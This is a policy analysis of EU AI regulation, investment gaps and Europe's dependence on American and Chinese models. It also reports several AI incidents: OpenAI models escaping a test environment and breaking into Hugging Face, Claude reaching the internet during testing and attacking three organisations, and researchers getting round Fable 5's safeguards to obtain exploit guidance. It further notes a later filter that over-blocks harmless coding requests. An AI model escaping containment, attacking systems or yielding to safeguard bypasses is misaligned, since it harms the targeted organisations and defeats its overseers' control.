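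Two older sets of rules govern training data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, a developer needs a legal ground for using personal data, and text collected from the web contains a lot of it. Developers usually claim a "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rights holder has opted out. The AI Act requires model developers to respect those opt-outs.

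American copyright law isn't obviously easier for developers. Courts decide whether training on copyrighted work counts as "fair use", and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books. European case law is at an early stage too. Pliauškaitė reported in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* in December 2026 that Europe's first generative AI case had reached the EU's Court of Justice.

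### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the part of the package that amends the AI Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. The final version, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring would have started to apply. Lawmakers postponed those duties by 16 months and the duties for high-risk AI in products by a year.

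| Rules | Who has to comply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Makers and users of AI | In force since February 2025, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Model developers | In force since August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Makers of generative AI | In force since 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones |
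| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Mainly makers, partly users | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | Mainly manufacturers | Start on 2 August 2028 |
| Personal data (GDPR) | Anyone who processes it | In force since 2018; changes under negotiation |

Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the AI Act. The dates for marking content come from a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, highlights eight changes, some of which add rules. One bans AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force* (2026).

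Several changes do make compliance easier for companies. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. All small and medium-sized companies can now use a simpler form of quality management that was previously open only to the very smallest. AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component.

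Industrial machinery also moves out of the main high-risk regime, so that manufacturers don't have to satisfy two overlapping laws. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Siemens, which makes factory equipment, probably gains more from this change than from the delay.

For systems already on sale, the postponement also extends past the new deadline. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027, just before the deadline, can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, which apply only once the company significantly changes the tool's design.

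The Omnibus left the main duties of model developers in place, so the *Stop the Clock* campaign got no delay for general-purpose models, though it got most of the delay it wanted for high-risk systems. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported that industry found the simplification too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

The data rules have not changed yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that national governments had agreed on 21 October to make personal data easier to use for AI training. *Digital Omnibus*, a page published by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv on 7 December, reports that negotiations on the Omnibus in the Parliament have paused because the largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, is split. On 11 November the Commission proposed a further law, the Digital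 Fairness Act, which deals with manipulative and addictive online design. Companies that doubt the EU's commitment to simplification will probably cite this proposal.

### Whether the timing fits

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for model developers began a year later. Its high-risk duties have not taken effect. Europe's gap with the United States and China is much older than the Act, as the investment totals since 2013 show. Google bought London-based DeepMind in 2014, four years before the GDPR took effect and seven years before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

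Laws can have effects before they apply, because companies and investors prepare for them. The gap in private investment grew sharply in 2025, the first full year after the Act became law. But European investment rose slightly that year. The gap grew because investors put large sums into a few fast-growing American companies, which European law can't explain.

Britain offers a rough test, because it left the EU before the AI Act and has no equivalent law. British AI companies attracted $5.9 billion of private investment in 2025, and EU companies attracted about $15 billion. Assuming GDP of roughly $4 trillion for Britain and $20 trillion for the EU, this investment was 0.15% of GDP in Britain and 0.075% in the EU, compared with 0.95% in the United States.

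If the AI Act were the only reason for the difference in investment between Britain and the EU, scrapping it would double EU investment to about $30 billion. The EU would need $190 billion to match the American rate, so this would close less than a tenth of the gap.

Even that estimate is probably too high, since London has other advantages, including a large financial centre and DeepMind's former staff. But British companies have to follow the AI Act when they sell in the EU, so Britain is partly affected by it too. The comparison also can't measure the effect of the GDPR, because Britain kept almost the same data protection law.

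The evidence against the GDPR is stronger. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in EU technology start-ups fell relative to investment in American ones after the GDPR took effect in 2018. In a later study, Mert Demirer and colleagues used a cloud provider's records and found that, two years after the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American firms.

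These effects on money and data, both of which AI companies need, are material. But they are much smaller than the gap in AI investment between Europe and America, which invests 12 times as much relative to GDP. Both studies also cover technology companies before the rise of large language models, so their results may not apply to a company like Mistral.

### Whether the same rules bind foreign companies

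The AI Act applies worldwide to companies that put AI on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. OpenAI therefore has the same duties as Mistral when it sells a model in France. The GDPR also applies to foreign companies. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about a month in 2023, and in 2025 it moved to block the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

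The same rules can affect companies differently. A start-up in Munich usually finds its first customers in Europe, so it has to comply with European law while it is small. One in San Francisco can grow at home first and deal with European law once it has lawyers. If the law makes a product too difficult to offer in Europe, the American company can also stay out of that market for a while, which would cost the Munich company most of its sales.

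Fixed costs also take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A compliance team with a hypothetical cost of $5 million a year would use about 1.25% of Mistral's revenue and 0.02% of OpenAI's, based on Stanford HAI's revenue figures. That is a real disadvantage for Mistral, but it explains little of the difference in size between the two companies.

The rules are probably harder to enforce against Chinese developers. A European company can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own servers, as Ecosia's supplier does. The developer in China may have no office, staff or revenue in the EU, so a fine would be hard to collect. European companies that compete with free Chinese models therefore have more reason to complain about the rules than those that compete with OpenAI.

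### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act date from 2021, before lawmakers had finished it, and they vary widely. The Commission drew on a study it had commissioned from a group led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. The Commission estimated that for a typical high-risk system costing €170,000, compliance work would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and checks another €3,000 to €7,500, or 5% to 9% of the system's price in total. The Commission was defending its own proposal, so it had a reason to prefer low figures.

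The Center for Data Innovation estimated that EU regulation would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The centre belongs to a Washington think tank that receives money from large technology companies. The team that carried out the Commission's study objected that the centre had misused its figures, partly by including the cost of work that careful companies would do anyway.

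Even the higher estimate, about €6 billion ($7 billion) a year, is small compared with the $265 billion by which private AI investment in the United States exceeded Europe's in 2025. If the Act had kept EU investment a fifth below its potential, removing it would have raised the 2025 total from $15 billion to about $19 billion. Both estimates predate the rules for general-purpose models, so neither is much help in estimating what the Act costs Mistral.

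The EU has since admitted that the burden was "heavier than expected". In the preamble to the Omnibus, EU lawmakers blame delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A standard turns a general requirement, such as adequate accuracy, into something an engineer can test. Without one, each company has to guess what will satisfy the authorities and may pay for legal advice. By this account, the EU could have avoided much of the extra cost by finishing the standards on time, without weakening the Act.

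### Uncertainty, capital and 27 markets

Some critics thought the seven chief executives had picked the wrong problem. David Soldani, a senior vice president at Rakuten Mobile, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe had fallen behind in computing platforms rather than applications, according to The Stack. Daniel Keiper-Knorr of the venture capital firm Speedinvest argued that no grant or subsidy could do as much as a single European capital market, because each national market is too small. He invests in start-ups and would benefit from such a market, but the evidence on large funding rounds supports his argument.

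The best reply is that legal uncertainty is one reason capital is scarce. Investors can estimate a known cost more easily than the cost of a duty whose technical standard doesn't exist and whose start date may move. The Omnibus made this worse in one way, because companies that had spent money preparing for August 2026 learned only that summer that they could have waited, while competitors that hadn't prepared lost nothing. Companies facing the new deadlines may reasonably bet on another delay.

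An investor who saw a one-in-five chance that EU rules would make a start-up worthless should pay about a fifth less for its shares. That would hurt the founders, but it is far smaller than a twelvefold difference in investment.

A modest disadvantage might still tip a whole industry towards another continent, because investors, founders and engineers like to be where the others already are. But this argument applies equally to language barriers, small pension funds and cautious customers, so it gives no reason to single out regulation. Britain has no AI Act, yet it has not attracted an AI industry on the American scale.

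Fragmentation and regulation also overlap, because authorities in the 27 member states can interpret the same EU law differently. A company selling a high-risk system across the Union may have to satisfy several of them. In the Omnibus, EU lawmakers acknowledged the danger of inconsistent interpretations and moved some supervision to the Commission. Consistent answers from the authorities might help a small software company more than a shorter list of duties would. The proposed 28th regime would not provide them, because it deals with company law.

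### The case for keeping the rules

The technologist Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that competitiveness depends on good regulation, because people invest and do business where the rules are clear and enforcement is predictable. On this view, the EU should make its rules more reliable, not just reduce their number, and Berjon thinks most of the data provisions in the Commission's Omnibus would work against the package's own aims. The argument is plausible for a hospital that wants assurance before buying a diagnostic system. It is harder to apply to frontier models, since European organisations already buy American ones in large numbers.

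Privacy groups oppose the data changes on grounds of rights rather than growth. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner who founded noyb, warned that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use". noyb's article *KI* responds to a leaked document from Ireland, which was chairing the governments' negotiations, and calls the governments' plan "digital expropriation".

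The privacy groups' objection also matters for the gap. American companies such as Google and Meta hold far more data about Europeans than any European AI company, so they could gain the most if the EU let everyone train on personal data more freely. The business associations might answer that American companies can already train on plenty of data at home, so European companies need the change more. Which effect is larger depends on how the final text treats data that only the big platforms hold. Requiring the platforms to share some of it would help European developers more than a general permission to use it.

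Others defend the rules because of the dangers of AI itself. Kristo Lehtonen of Sitra, a Finnish public fund, thinks Europe's risk-based law provides the means to manage the risks that AI developers warn about, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for safer AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil-society groups urged EU leaders in November to support full enforcement. These arguments would hold even if the rules slowed European companies somewhat. A government may reasonably accept a small loss of investment in return for fewer accidents, and the best available figures suggest that the loss from the AI Act is small.

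### Supervising models made elsewhere

The EU develops few frontier models but is now one of their main supervisors. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover. At the revenue rate Stanford HAI gives for OpenAI, the maximum fine would be about $750 million.

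The Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems made by the same corporate group as the model they are built on, and to AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect a company's premises, copy its records and require it to explain its system. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

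During those inspections, officials may enter only premises in the EU, but OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in the United States. To learn what happened there, the AI Office has to rely on documents, interviews and access to the models. Companies risk fines for misleading answers, but officials still need to know what to ask.

The first test of these powers came from accidents in American laboratories. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies questions in October, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation.

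The Commission had not formally opened investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic by early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the models had affected any organisations in the EU.

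The companies have a serious legal defence. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers questioned in October whether the Act covered them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also may not apply if a model was already on sale when the company tested it. If the companies win, the EU will have very little power over frontier models during testing, when these models escaped, despite its strict rules for selling them.

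The AI Office is also short of staff. Its AI safety unit has about 40 people, according to a *New York Times* report that Uuk summarises. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Forty specialists can read incident reports and run some tests, but they would struggle to keep up with several American and Chinese developers that each release new models every few months.

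National governments are further behind. They had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise AI systems in their countries. According to a Politico report relayed by Guancha, the Commission confirmed in November 2026 that Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen one, and ten other countries had made only provisional choices. The delays affect small companies in these countries that want to know whether their products are high-risk. They also affect people whose images end up in "nudification" apps, because national authorities have to enforce most of the ban on these apps. They don't affect the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, which the AI Office handles.

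## What dependence on foreign AI puts at risk

The EU can fine an American developer but can't make the American government let Europeans use that developer's models. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and Europe lost both within hours. The order did Europe little damage and probably wasn't aimed at it, but many European politicians took it as proof that Europe was losing its technological sovereignty, as The54's signatories later argued. The dependence is real, but Europe could remove much of the risk by making sure it can change suppliers quickly, which would cost far less than building a frontier developer.

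### Four meanings of sovereignty

"Technological sovereignty" covers at least four things:

- Access means being able to use a service today.
- Control means having a say over its terms: the price, the permitted uses, what happens to the data and when the developer changes the model.
- Ownership means that the supplier belongs to Europeans and answers to European courts.
- Replaceability means being able to move to something nearly as good before the loss does much harm.

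Britain had access to American AI but no control over it. Its AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model before any EU body did, but when Downing Street asked the White House to exempt Britain from the June order, it was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Ecosia's switch from Mistral to Chinese models shows that a company can replace the models it uses without owning the alternatives. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, finds that a region can likewise be strong in regulation or applications and weak in chips or cloud computing.

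Europe already neither owns nor controls the leading general-purpose models, but it can still lose access to them or the ability to replace them. Replacing them for ordinary office work has probably become easier since 2024, because the best open-weight models have gained on them. The signatories write as if all of this were a single thing, sovereignty, that Europe has and could lose.

| Case | Access | Control over terms | European ownership | Replaceability |
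|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital using an American model through a cloud service | Yes, while the developer and Washington allow it | Little | No | Good for most tasks |
| Hospital running a Chinese open-weight model itself | Yes, for the copy it has | A lot | No | Good |
| European bank using Claude Mythos 5.2 | Only if Anthropic approves it | Little | No | Poor for advanced cyber defence |
| Hospital using Mistral's cloud service | Yes | Some, with European courts behind it | Mostly | Good |

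### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has much stronger safeguards and is for general use, while Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of cyber defenders. The US government's order to suspend access arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

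Officials acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the method got the model to identify several software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Every older model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but some of the officials involved reportedly also came to think the document that caused the alarm was misleading.

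The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. European customers had access for three days, then lost it for less than three weeks. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued at the time that these customers could do most of the same work, except for some cyber defence, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or open-weight models. A long ban on a model that European companies had spent a year building into their products would do far more harm.

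Fable 5 came back with a new safety filter that Anthropic had trained in close cooperation with the American government. The filter blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised American officials expanded early access to future models that matter for national security. European customers got their access back, but they had no say in these decisions, and Washington gained more influence over the terms of access.

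The law professor Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order wasn't a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government then needed a legal power it could use at once, and export control was the strongest available. Export law restricts what foreigners may receive, not what Americans may do at home, so the order had to single out foreigners.

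The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) takes the opposite view, that Washington deliberately targeted users outside the United States. Christakis is more convincing about the motive, since Americans lost the models too. But on 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, while European partners had to keep waiting.

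France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, defines a kill switch as the power to cut off access arbitrarily "in order to coerce or punish us", according to The National. The June order doesn't fit this definition well, but an older case that the French council mentions fits it better. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, can no longer use American digital services because the United States has imposed sanctions on him. His case suggests that a deliberate cut-off is possible, though going from one judge to a whole allied country would be a very large step.

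### How long Europe waited for Mythos

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited about five months for access to Anthropic's AI model Mythos. Anthropic announced the first version in April 2026 and limited it mainly to vetted American organisations, which used it to find flaws in their software before attackers could. Mythos found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank pressed for access because European banks use much of the same software. BNP Paribas and Mistral began work on a European alternative.

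Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that ENISA could join its testing programme. The two sides still had to settle the conditions, including how much access the company would have to EU systems, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. ENISA seems to have had only an offer when the American order followed, although some reports list it among the organisations that the order cut off. The agency got Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

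It is hard to divide the blame for this delay between Anthropic and Washington. The export controls lasted only 18 days of the five months, but Anthropic kept coordinating with the American government about foreign partners after they ended. The order also didn't affect all early users equally. The American companies Dragos and Cisco kept access to the preview version, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

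OpenAI was much quicker, and ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The privacy association IAPP reported that OpenAI had already offered the Commission an earlier model in the spring, while Anthropic was declining an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament. Competition between American developers may therefore have helped Europe about as much as political pressure did, but competition would help much less against a government order that covered all of them.

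ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. A single version can make a considerable difference. In a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic still decides which organisations may use Mythos 5.2, and by default it keeps their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

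It is unclear how much the wait harmed Europe. Microsoft, Apple and Google were among the early partners, and they presumably fixed their products for European customers as well. But European authorities couldn't use the model to look for flaws in their own systems, and they had no comparable substitute.

Open-weight models didn't fill that gap. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the British and American governments tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July. It reached step 17 on average in a 32-step break-in to a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In another test, it failed in all 41 attempts to gain full control of a program, while the best closed models succeeded about 20 times. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller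 difference.

The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for regular access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend negotiating guarantees of access in advance. On 12 June, the American order would have overridden a company's guarantee, so a useful agreement would have to include the American government.

### Two ways to run a hospital's AI

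Between 70% and 80% of Europeans use American AI models, according to The National, though the figure presumably covers only people who use AI. Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses an American model through a cloud service to summarise patients' notes. Processing the notes in a French data centre may help with privacy, but as the French council points out, hosting on French soil wouldn't stop an American company from cutting off its service. The American developer also decides when to retire the model and what it will refuse to do.

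Replacing the model is fairly easy in this case. The hospital could send the same notes to another developer's model after a few weeks of testing, and in June 2026 a hospital that used Claude Opus 4.8 wouldn't have had to do anything. Replacing the model would be harder if it were part of a certified medical device, because the manufacturer would probably have to repeat some of its safety checks. The hospital should find out whether the model is part of such a device before it signs a contract.

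If the hospital runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, nobody in China can switch it off, the notes stay in the building, and the model changes only when the hospital changes it. But the hospital needs hardware and staff to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. That would fill 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Servers usually hold eight such chips, so the hospital would need three full servers, or 24 chips, at a cost of about $840,000 at the Colossus price. A large university hospital could afford that, and a smaller one could run a smaller model or rent space from a European cloud company.

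Even with open weights, the hospital can't fully check what the developer trained the model to do, though it can test how the model behaves. The hospital also depends on the developer for newer versions, and the Chinese government now wants more say over those.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The American order did nearly the reverse by stopping foreigners from using a service. China's draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until China publishes a final list, exporters must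 register these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The Lyon hospital could therefore keep using the model it has already downloaded, but it might not get the next one. That would be much less disruptive than a sudden cut-off, because a model that summarised notes well in November will do it equally well in March, and the hospital would have many months to look for a replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are a more capable backup than people assume, but also a more politically exposed one. The Chinese draft supports the point about political exposure.

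### ASML and its limits as leverage

Europe's best counterweight is ASML, the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's best chips, relies on these machines. In principle, Europe could use this position to secure access to AI models as well as to the chips that Aghion, Vestager and their co-authors have in mind.

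An embargo would work slowly, though, whereas Anthropic's models disappeared in one evening. Machines that ASML has already delivered would keep making chips, so a ban on new ones would mainly hold back factories that open a year or more later. ASML could do damage faster by withholding spare parts and maintenance, but that would also interrupt Europe's chip supply, and it would first hurt companies in Taiwan and South Korea, not the United States.

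Brussels also could not order an embargo on ASML's machines by itself, because the company's export licences come from the Dutch government. That government has its own relationship with Washington to protect, and under American pressure it has already kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. The machines contain American technology, including light sources from ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, which gives the United States a way to retaliate against the company directly. The United States could also restrict the chips and cloud services that Europe buys.

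ASML is therefore more useful in negotiations over long-term access than as a response to a sudden cut-off. AI Frontiers suggests Europe work with Japan, South Korea and other countries that supply parts of the chip industry, since together they would be harder to ignore. But keeping several countries in agreement would be more difficult, and the Asian members rely on the United States for their defence.

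According to AI Frontiers, data centres are another source of leverage. Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent computing capacity from a direct competitor, so it would presumably value more capacity in Europe. A company with much of its equipment and revenue in Europe would lobby hard against an export ban. But hosting such companies conflicts with the aim of reserving European data centres for European developers. Washington also issued its order in June despite the cost to Anthropic.

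### Buying from European suppliers

The54's signatories would reduce dependence partly by making governments early customers of European AI providers and steering EU IT budgets to them. In 2025 more than 90 companies, including Airbus, similarly called for a "Buy European" policy and a European supply chain for digital technology, according to Nover, in *Europe's biggest companies want to "Buy European"*.

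According to *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato, 2026), the EU spends about $300 billion a year on IT products and services, most of them American. That figure includes spending by private companies. Moving 1% of it to European AI companies would bring them $3 billion a year, more than seven times Mistral's revenue. But the request in the letter is only for public money, and the direct effect would be far smaller if "EU IT budgets" means those of the EU's own institutions.

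On 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order, the Commission presented a technology sovereignty package to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Von der Leyen said that Europe couldn't risk depending on others for technologies that "keep our hospitals running", as Fortune (2026) reported. The package contains two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and the Chips Act 2.0, and strategies for open-source software and for digital technology in the energy sector.

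The cloud law would create four levels of sovereignty for cloud services that hold public-sector data:

1. Level 1 is a basic standard that the large American cloud companies could meet.
2. Level 2 would admit "sovereign clouds" that use American technology but have a European majority owner.
3. Level 3 would exclude American providers unless the Commission granted an exception.
4. Level 4 would require full EU control. Blancato expects it to cover only about 1% of public-sector data, such as defence records.

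These levels would protect data better than they would protect access to models. If a level 2 cloud had offered Fable 5 in June, its European owner couldn't have kept the model running for French or German users without Anthropic breaking American law. Each national government would also enforce the levels itself, so American companies might win contracts in the more lenient countries.

The package has no general "Buy European" rule. France favours one, while Germany wants a policy more open to foreign suppliers. Blancato says the Commission left the rule out to avoid American retaliation. The French council wanted the package to do more to increase demand, including by giving European suppliers preference in public purchasing. The signatories are therefore asking for something the Commission has already backed away from, though they don't mention the package when they ask for it.

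The package aims for €422 billion in total investment, according to Fortune. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) divides this into €200 billion for data centres, €120 billion for chips, €100 billion for cloud services, AI and gigafactories, and €2 billion for open source. Most of this is private money that the Commission hopes to attract.

The European Parliament debated the package on 16 June, according to AK Europa, which represents Austrian employees in Brussels. The two laws then entered the EU's legislative process, where the Parliament and national governments could still add a European preference. The Anthropic episode has strengthened the political case for one. A law of this size usually takes more than a year to pass, so a hospital or ministry choosing an AI supplier now can't count on the new rules.

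In November 2025 Mozilla, Mistral, Ecosia and dozens of other organisations signed the Open Source Initiative's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), which asks governments to change tendering rules that favour closed products and to reserve public computing capacity for open projects. These changes would make AI suppliers easier to replace, because a customer can move an open model from one cloud company to another. The Commission's strategy encourages public bodies to adopt open-source software but doesn't require it. Its €2 billion over seven years is less than €300 million a year, or roughly a thousandth of what the EU spends on IT.

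### What a European preference would cost

A rule that favours local suppliers can leave public offices with worse tools at a higher price. Mistral Large 4, for example, costs 62% more per task than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and is much less capable. A hospital required to use it for everything would pay a lot for independence, and its patients might be worse off. Poorer tools can also weaken security. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said that Europe was "better off without" Anthropic's two models because of the risk of misuse. Christakis replies that without them, European banks and hospitals would be less able to find their own weaknesses.

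Supporters of a preference can answer that it needn't cover everything. If the hospital sent a tenth of its work to Mistral and the rest to OpenAI, its bill would rise by about 6%. It would then have a second system that its staff already knew how to use, and it could move the remaining work within days if it had to. The extra expense seems reasonable for emergency care or a power grid, but not for drafting press releases.

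Governments could also require any AI supplier, European or foreign, to let customers switch to another model. A public contract might oblige the supplier to use standard interfaces and to prove once a year that the customer can switch. An American company could meet these terms, so Washington would have less reason to retaliate. The rule would protect people who use AI in Europe, but it might send no extra money to European developers, which is a drawback for The54.

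The other common objection is that a European model would still run on American chips, as Mistral's do, because Europe has no substitute at the same scale. The United States has already shown it is willing to restrict chip sales to EU countries. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put much of eastern Europe in a less favoured group than western Europe, although the Trump administration dropped the rule in 2025 before companies had to comply.

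The Chips Act 2.0 is supposed to reduce this dependence, partly by supporting a European factory for the most advanced AI chips. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, welcomed the package's attention to demand, according to TechRepublic's *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Package and Chips Act 2.0*. Blancato expects only a modest increase in manufacturing, because Europe's share of world chip production has stayed at 8% to 10% since the 1990s despite earlier subsidies.

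Depending on a foreign company for chips is less dangerous than depending on one for a running service. A hospital that owns its chips can keep using them after an export ban, until they break or become too slow to be worth the electricity. A ban would stop Europe from adding computing capacity and, within a few years, leave it with outdated equipment. That would seriously hurt a developer like Mistral, which needs new chips for every generation of models, but the hospital would have time to find another supplier or wait for the dispute to end.

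## Building frontier models or spreading the use of AI

A hospital that can change suppliers quickly doesn't need a European frontier model. The54's signatories and Ursula von der Leyen disagree mainly about whether Europe as a whole needs one. She argues that Europe can gain the most by using AI well, whoever develops it, and estimates of the income at stake mostly support her. Her argument is weaker for cybersecurity and research, where having the best model matters. It would be weaker still if American developers began keeping their best models for their own use.

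### The case for building

People who want Europe to compete at the frontier expect a few developers' models to do a large share of the economy's mental work. They expect customers to pay a lot for the best models, so much of the profit, and the tax on it, would go to the countries where those developers are based. The developers and their governments would also decide who gets the models and when. In August 2026 the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned that Europe could become a spectator that sends its skilled workers abroad and pays dearly for imported AI, according to The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026).

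Thomas Bolander, a professor of logic and AI at the Technical University of Denmark, thinks it is dangerous for Europe not to control the whole chain from model to product. In B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026), he says that many algorithmic breakthroughs are still to come and could produce stronger models that use less energy. A method that halves the computing needed for a given result would help a region with few chips, but it would also help a company with 200,000 chips. It would let Europe overtake the leaders only if Europeans found it first and kept it secret for a while.

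In *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, argues more modestly that Europe "does not need to win the scaling race" but does need enough technical depth in models and hardware to stay good at applying AI. Frontier expertise builds on itself and includes the ability to evaluate other people's systems. A team that has never trained a large model will struggle to tell whether a supplier's claims are true, or why a model fails on its data. This is a good reason to have one or two serious European developers, even if they never lead the field.

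The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* argues that Europe should aim for technology leadership. It reports that governments have carried out only 11% of the nearly 400 recommendations in Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, and blames a weak political response rather than a lack of ideas. The institute gets much of its funding from the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle builds AI data centres. The 11% figure also weakens the paper's case for technology leadership, because a strategy that needs many more joint decisions from governments has poor prospects if they act on only one recommendation in nine.

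### Von der Leyen's position

Von der Leyen set out the opposing view on 16 September 2026 in her State of the Union address, the Commission president's yearly speech to the European Parliament in Strasbourg. "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology," she said, "to be the ones who draw the greatest value from it." She wanted AI to move beyond screens into factories and hospital wards. European manufacturers, farms and hospitals hold enormous amounts of data, and she expects companies to use it to solve practical problems and raise productivity.

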